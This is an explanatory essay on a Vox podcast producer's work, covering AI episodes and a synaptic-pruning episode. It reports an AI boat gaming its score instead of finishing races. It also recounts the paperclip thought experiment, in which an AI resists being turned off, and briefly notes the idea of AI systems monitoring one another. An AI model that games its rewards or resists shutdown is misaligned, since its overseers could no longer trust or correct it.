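*The Black Box* came out on 12 and 19 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. Noam Hassenfeld hosted, reported and produced both episodes. Vox reran the first on *Today, Explained* on 1 September. The notes to Hassenfeld's *We don't know how AI works…* (2023) list Resnick and Wells as editors, "with help from" Pinkerton and Hoddinott. That help could have ranged from working through several drafts to making a few comments on one. These credits are for the rerun, which may differ slightly from the July episode.

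In the original broadcast of the second episode, Hassenfeld thanks the same two editors, with help only from Hoddinott. Pinkerton comes up only in a joke, sitting in a dark room at the "Octopus Hospital" and listening to a prophecy about a bird who will save the species.

The first episode is about why researchers can't explain how systems like ChatGPT do what they do. One example is AlphaGo, a Google program that beat top human players at the board game Go. Kelsey Piper, who covered AI for Vox, says in the episode that such a program will sometimes find a brilliant move that no Go master would have thought of. The players can see that the move works, but they don't know how the program found it.

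In *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (2024), Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who also does research at the AI company Anthropic, explains why programmers can't trace a strange result from ChatGPT to a line of code, as they can with ordinary software. Someone who looks inside sees "millions of numbers flipping around a few hundred times a second" and has no idea what they mean. Researchers have since borrowed techniques from neuroscience to study language models, but in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared the models to a tomato plant, which people can grow without knowing how it works. In May 2026, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) still described the black box as a problem that its researchers were building tools to solve.

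The second episode is about how to get AI to do what people want, and its main example is a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was working at OpenAI when he had an AI teach itself the game. He expected it to learn to finish the course, but the game gave points for hitting power-ups and none for finishing first. One lagoon was full of power-ups that came back after a few seconds, so the AI learned to spin its boat around there, on fire and crashing into other boats, and got a higher score than it could have by racing.

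Hassenfeld calls this the alignment problem, meaning that an AI's solution may not fit its designers' values. He then discusses cases outside games, including a hiring tool that Amazon began working on in 2014. Amazon gave the tool ten years of résumés and had it find patterns associated with stronger candidates. Because Amazon had mostly preferred men, the tool learned to mark down résumés with the word "women's", as in "captain of a women's chess club". Amazon tested the tool but never used it to hire anyone. The case resembles the imaginary résumé search in Pinkerton's NPR story, except that the bias came from the company's own hiring rather than from news text.

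Hassenfeld says Uber left jaywalkers out of the training data for its self-driving cars, one of which killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Google's photo app labeled two Black people as gorillas, and some former employees thought the company hadn't included enough Black people in the app's training data.

The boat failed by doing exactly what the score rewarded, while the photo app got the answer wrong. The boat is also a poor example of a black box, since Amodei worked out what had happened by looking at how the game gave out points. It relates to the first episode because such failures are hard to predict when nobody understands the system, especially in a setting more complicated than a game.

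Piper gives two reasons why companies and armies might use AI for important decisions anyway. It's cheaper than paying people to read thousands of applications, and anyone who holds back may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Hassenfeld adds a third, that AI might solve problems people can't. The US Defense Department was studying whether AI could help soldiers decide which wounded people to treat first. In 2021, a UN panel found that a Turkish drone may have killed soldiers in Libya without a human ordering it to fire.

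Piper mainly worries that people will come to trust an AI because its advice works well at first. When it recommends something odd, they will assume it has seen something they missed. Eventually they will follow a recommendation with a side effect that nobody considered, which could happen even if the AI doesn't want to hurt anyone.

Sigal Samuel, who covers AI and ethics for Vox, discusses what could be done. Researchers could try to understand the models, but the complexity that makes them hard to understand may also make them powerful. They could have one AI monitor another, but then they would need some way to trust the monitor. Samuel has more hope for regulation, and likes the European Union's plan to make companies show that products in high-risk areas are safe. She says drug companies already have to do this and sees no reason AI companies shouldn't.

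Hassenfeld answers that regulators have agreed tests for drugs, whereas researchers often learn what an AI can do only after its release. Hassenfeld also says that governments haven't had much success in holding big technology companies to account. Samuel herself suspects that when these companies ask for regulation, they want the appearance of oversight while keeping control of their data.

Samuel mainly wants to slow AI development down. Governments could restrict the chips needed for the largest models, or companies could keep doing research but release less of it. She is "reasonably optimistic" because societies have held back from human cloning and some genetic experiments. Cloning is an encouraging precedent, though there was never as much money in it as in AI. Samuel doesn't support an indefinite ban on AI research because she thinks it would sacrifice new drugs and economic growth.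 Hassenfeld mentions an op-ed in *Time* that called for such a ban but doesn't name its writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is the central figure in the first episode of *Good Robot*.

### Good Robot

Julia Longoria hosted *Good Robot*, a series about AI that *Unexplainable* made with Vox's Future Perfect section. She spent a year on the subject, according to Vox's *The beliefs AI is built on*. Vox (2025) announced the series on 5 March and said Longoria would permanently join the *Unexplainable* co-hosts, including Pinkerton.

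Pinkerton isn't mentioned in the credits for the first episode, which are at the end of The TED AI Show's rerun, *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). Gabrielle Berbey produced the episode, Diane Hodson and Wells edited it, and others did the sound and fact-checking. Dylan Matthews is listed under special thanks. Those credits cover only one of the four episodes, so Pinkerton may have helped with another.

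The episode, from 12 March, is about how some people came to fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Longoria goes to a gathering of rationalists, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog, *Less Wrong*. Rationalists try to think more clearly by correcting for their biases. Their best-known thought experiment is about an extremely intelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would resist being turned off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. It would understand that people care about art and children, but would still turn the galaxy into paperclips.

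Yudkowsky once wanted to build a superintelligent AI to end poverty and death, but at around 20 he decided that it would almost certainly go badly. Piper, who found the community at 15 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, summarizes his argument in two claims: people will probably be able to build an AI smarter than humans, perhaps soon, and doing so safely will be extraordinarily difficult.

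Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, took the first claim more seriously than the second. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring the company. Yudkowsky tells Longoria that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, "everyone will die". He takes no comfort in his influence, saying, "I did not get the thing I wanted."

Longoria then explains that a language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, so after "on Monday I went to the grocery" it will probably predict "store". OpenAI bet that a bigger model with more data would keep getting smarter. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote a useless perfume advertisement for the London Underground, and ChatGPT later wrote a passable one. Piper says Yudkowsky had hoped for a system whose every decision people understood from the start, and that large language models are "just the exact opposite".

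Longoria keeps asking the rationalists how a catastrophe would happen, and they answer with more thought experiments, such as a modern army fighting an 11th-century one. It's reasonable to say that nobody can predict the moves of a much smarter opponent, but that doesn't show that anyone will build such an opponent or that it would be hostile.

Longoria prefers a story from the writer Brian Christian, in which a little girl sweeps the floor, her father praises her, and she dumps the dirt back out to sweep it up again for more praise. The story illustrates the same mistake as the boat example and is much easier to picture than a galaxy of paperclips. By the end, Longoria is less worried about an apocalypse than about what AI is already doing and what OpenAI might do with recordings of Longoria's voice. Longoria discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI.

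Vox describes the other three episodes in its notes. The second, on 15 March, is about technologists who say AI is already causing harm and ask who is responsible. In a preview, one of them complains that thought experiments take up all the money and resources. The third, on 19 March, starts with a parable about a drowning child and covers whether AI can help people do the most good. The parable comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a child in front of them should also give money to save one far away. The last, on 22 March, is about what ordinary people can do to take control as AI spreads.

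### The teenage-brain episodes

In December 2025, Pinkerton hosted the second half of a two-part series about teenage brains. The series has a small connection to AI and received financial support from the Annie E. Casey Foundation.

The first part, on 8 December, begins with Longoria and Pinkerton together, just before Longoria's maternity leave. It covers the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which the National Institutes of Health started about a decade ago to find out what leads children to substance abuse. In Vox's *The quest to solve the mysteries of teen minds*, Raul Gonzalez Jr., who runs the Florida site, says researchers needed to start with children who hadn't yet tried drugs, so they could tell the risk factors for drug use from its consequences. They are following about 12,000 children at 21 sites from the age of nine, using questionnaires and brain scans. The study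 has led to more than 1,400 papers.

Pinkerton produced Unexplainable's *Diary of a teenage brain, part 2* (2025) and interviewed both main guests. Alison Barth is a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Saket Navlakha is a computer scientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who looks for useful algorithms in nature.

Young children's brains form trillions of synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. The brain later removes many of them in a process called pruning. Connections that carry a lot of signals get stronger, and those that carry few tend to disappear. Someone who plays the fiddle every day keeps the connections that fiddling uses, while someone who quits after one lesson may lose them.

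Barth and Navlakha think this waste has a purpose. Genes can't specify trillions of connections, and they don't contain information about whether a child will need to speak French or juggle. It's easier to start with too many connections and let experience determine which ones remain.

Navlakha cites a famous experiment in which researchers sewed one of a young cat's eyes shut. Neurons that would normally have responded to that eye came to respond to the open one. He thinks pruning explains how they did this without anything directing them. If a neuron starts out connected to both eyes, it can drop the connection that never carries a signal and strengthen the other.

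Engineers usually do the opposite, starting with a few links and adding more as needed. Over coffee, Barth mentioned pruning to Ziv Bar-Joseph, Navlakha's adviser at Carnegie Mellon, who kept interrupting to ask whether brains really did that. The three decided to test pruning as a way to design networks.

Pinkerton explains the method using the example of an airline that serves 100 cities but doesn't know where people want to go. It can afford to keep only 200 of the 4,950 possible direct routes. The airline starts by flying all of them and counting the passengers on each. Then it cuts the least popular routes, so some passengers have to change planes, which adds to the numbers on the remaining flights. It repeats the count and the cuts until 200 routes remain. The airline needs only the passenger count for each route, so it doesn't have to plan the whole network.

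In *Decreasing-Rate Pruning Optimizes the Construction of Efficient and Robust Distributed Networks* (2015), Navlakha, Barth and Bar-Joseph simulated this method, pruning, and two others. One, growing, began with just enough links to connect every point and added shortcuts along busy routes. The other placed links at random. In networks with an average of two links per point, pruning was 4.5 times as efficient as growing and 1.8 times as efficient as random placement, measured by the average length of a route. It was also more than 20 times more robust than growing, measured by the number of alternative routes if a link fails.

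The team also wanted to know how fast to prune, so they counted more than 20,000 synapses in 41 mice of different ages. Synapse density peaked 19 days after birth, then fell by about 40% over the next ten days and by only 11% over the ten after that. Copying this pattern in the simulations, with heavy cuts early and lighter ones later, made the sparsest networks 20% more efficient than cutting at a constant rate. This was a surprise, because delaying the heavy cuts would give the network more data to base them on.

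These results are a little less impressive than they sound on the podcast. Judging by the figures, growing did worse than random placement in the sparse networks, so it wasn't a very strong point of comparison. Pruning could also leave some pairs of points with no route between them, which growing never did. And extra roads are expensive to build, whereas a simulation can add thousands of extra links with almost no effort. In the episode, Navlakha himself gives this as the reason the idea seemed so strange at first.

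The networks in the study were not AI models, and Pinkerton brings up AI only briefly, to say that computer scientists now publish many papers on pruning artificial neural networks. This means removing connections from a model, often to make it smaller and reduce the computing power it needs. In the episode, the answer to whether the 2015 study inspired this work is "Probably not", since the two ideas may have developed separately. Pinkerton thanks two people in the credits for talking about pruning in AI, so Pinkerton evidently looked into the subject and left most of it out.

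### How Pinkerton came to cover AI

Pinkerton explains that the pruning story came from an interview about neuroscience. Barth was describing how brains prune themselves and mentioned having tried to reproduce the process outside the brain, which brought up the connection to computing.

Pinkerton doesn't say there or in the 2016 story why AI became a subject or how dangerous it might be. The opinions about risk in *The Black Box* and *Good Robot* are those of the people who voice them, and helping to edit an episode doesn't mean that Pinkerton agrees with it.

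AI is more clearly a regular subject for Hassenfeld than for Pinkerton. Hassenfeld's biography on the Aspen Ideas festival's site lists it first among the topics Hassenfeld has covered for *Unexplainable*. Pinkerton may have reported other AI stories for the show. None of Pinkerton's episodes on the directory StationLM is mainly about AI, but StationLM has analyzed only 20 of the show's 311 episodes.
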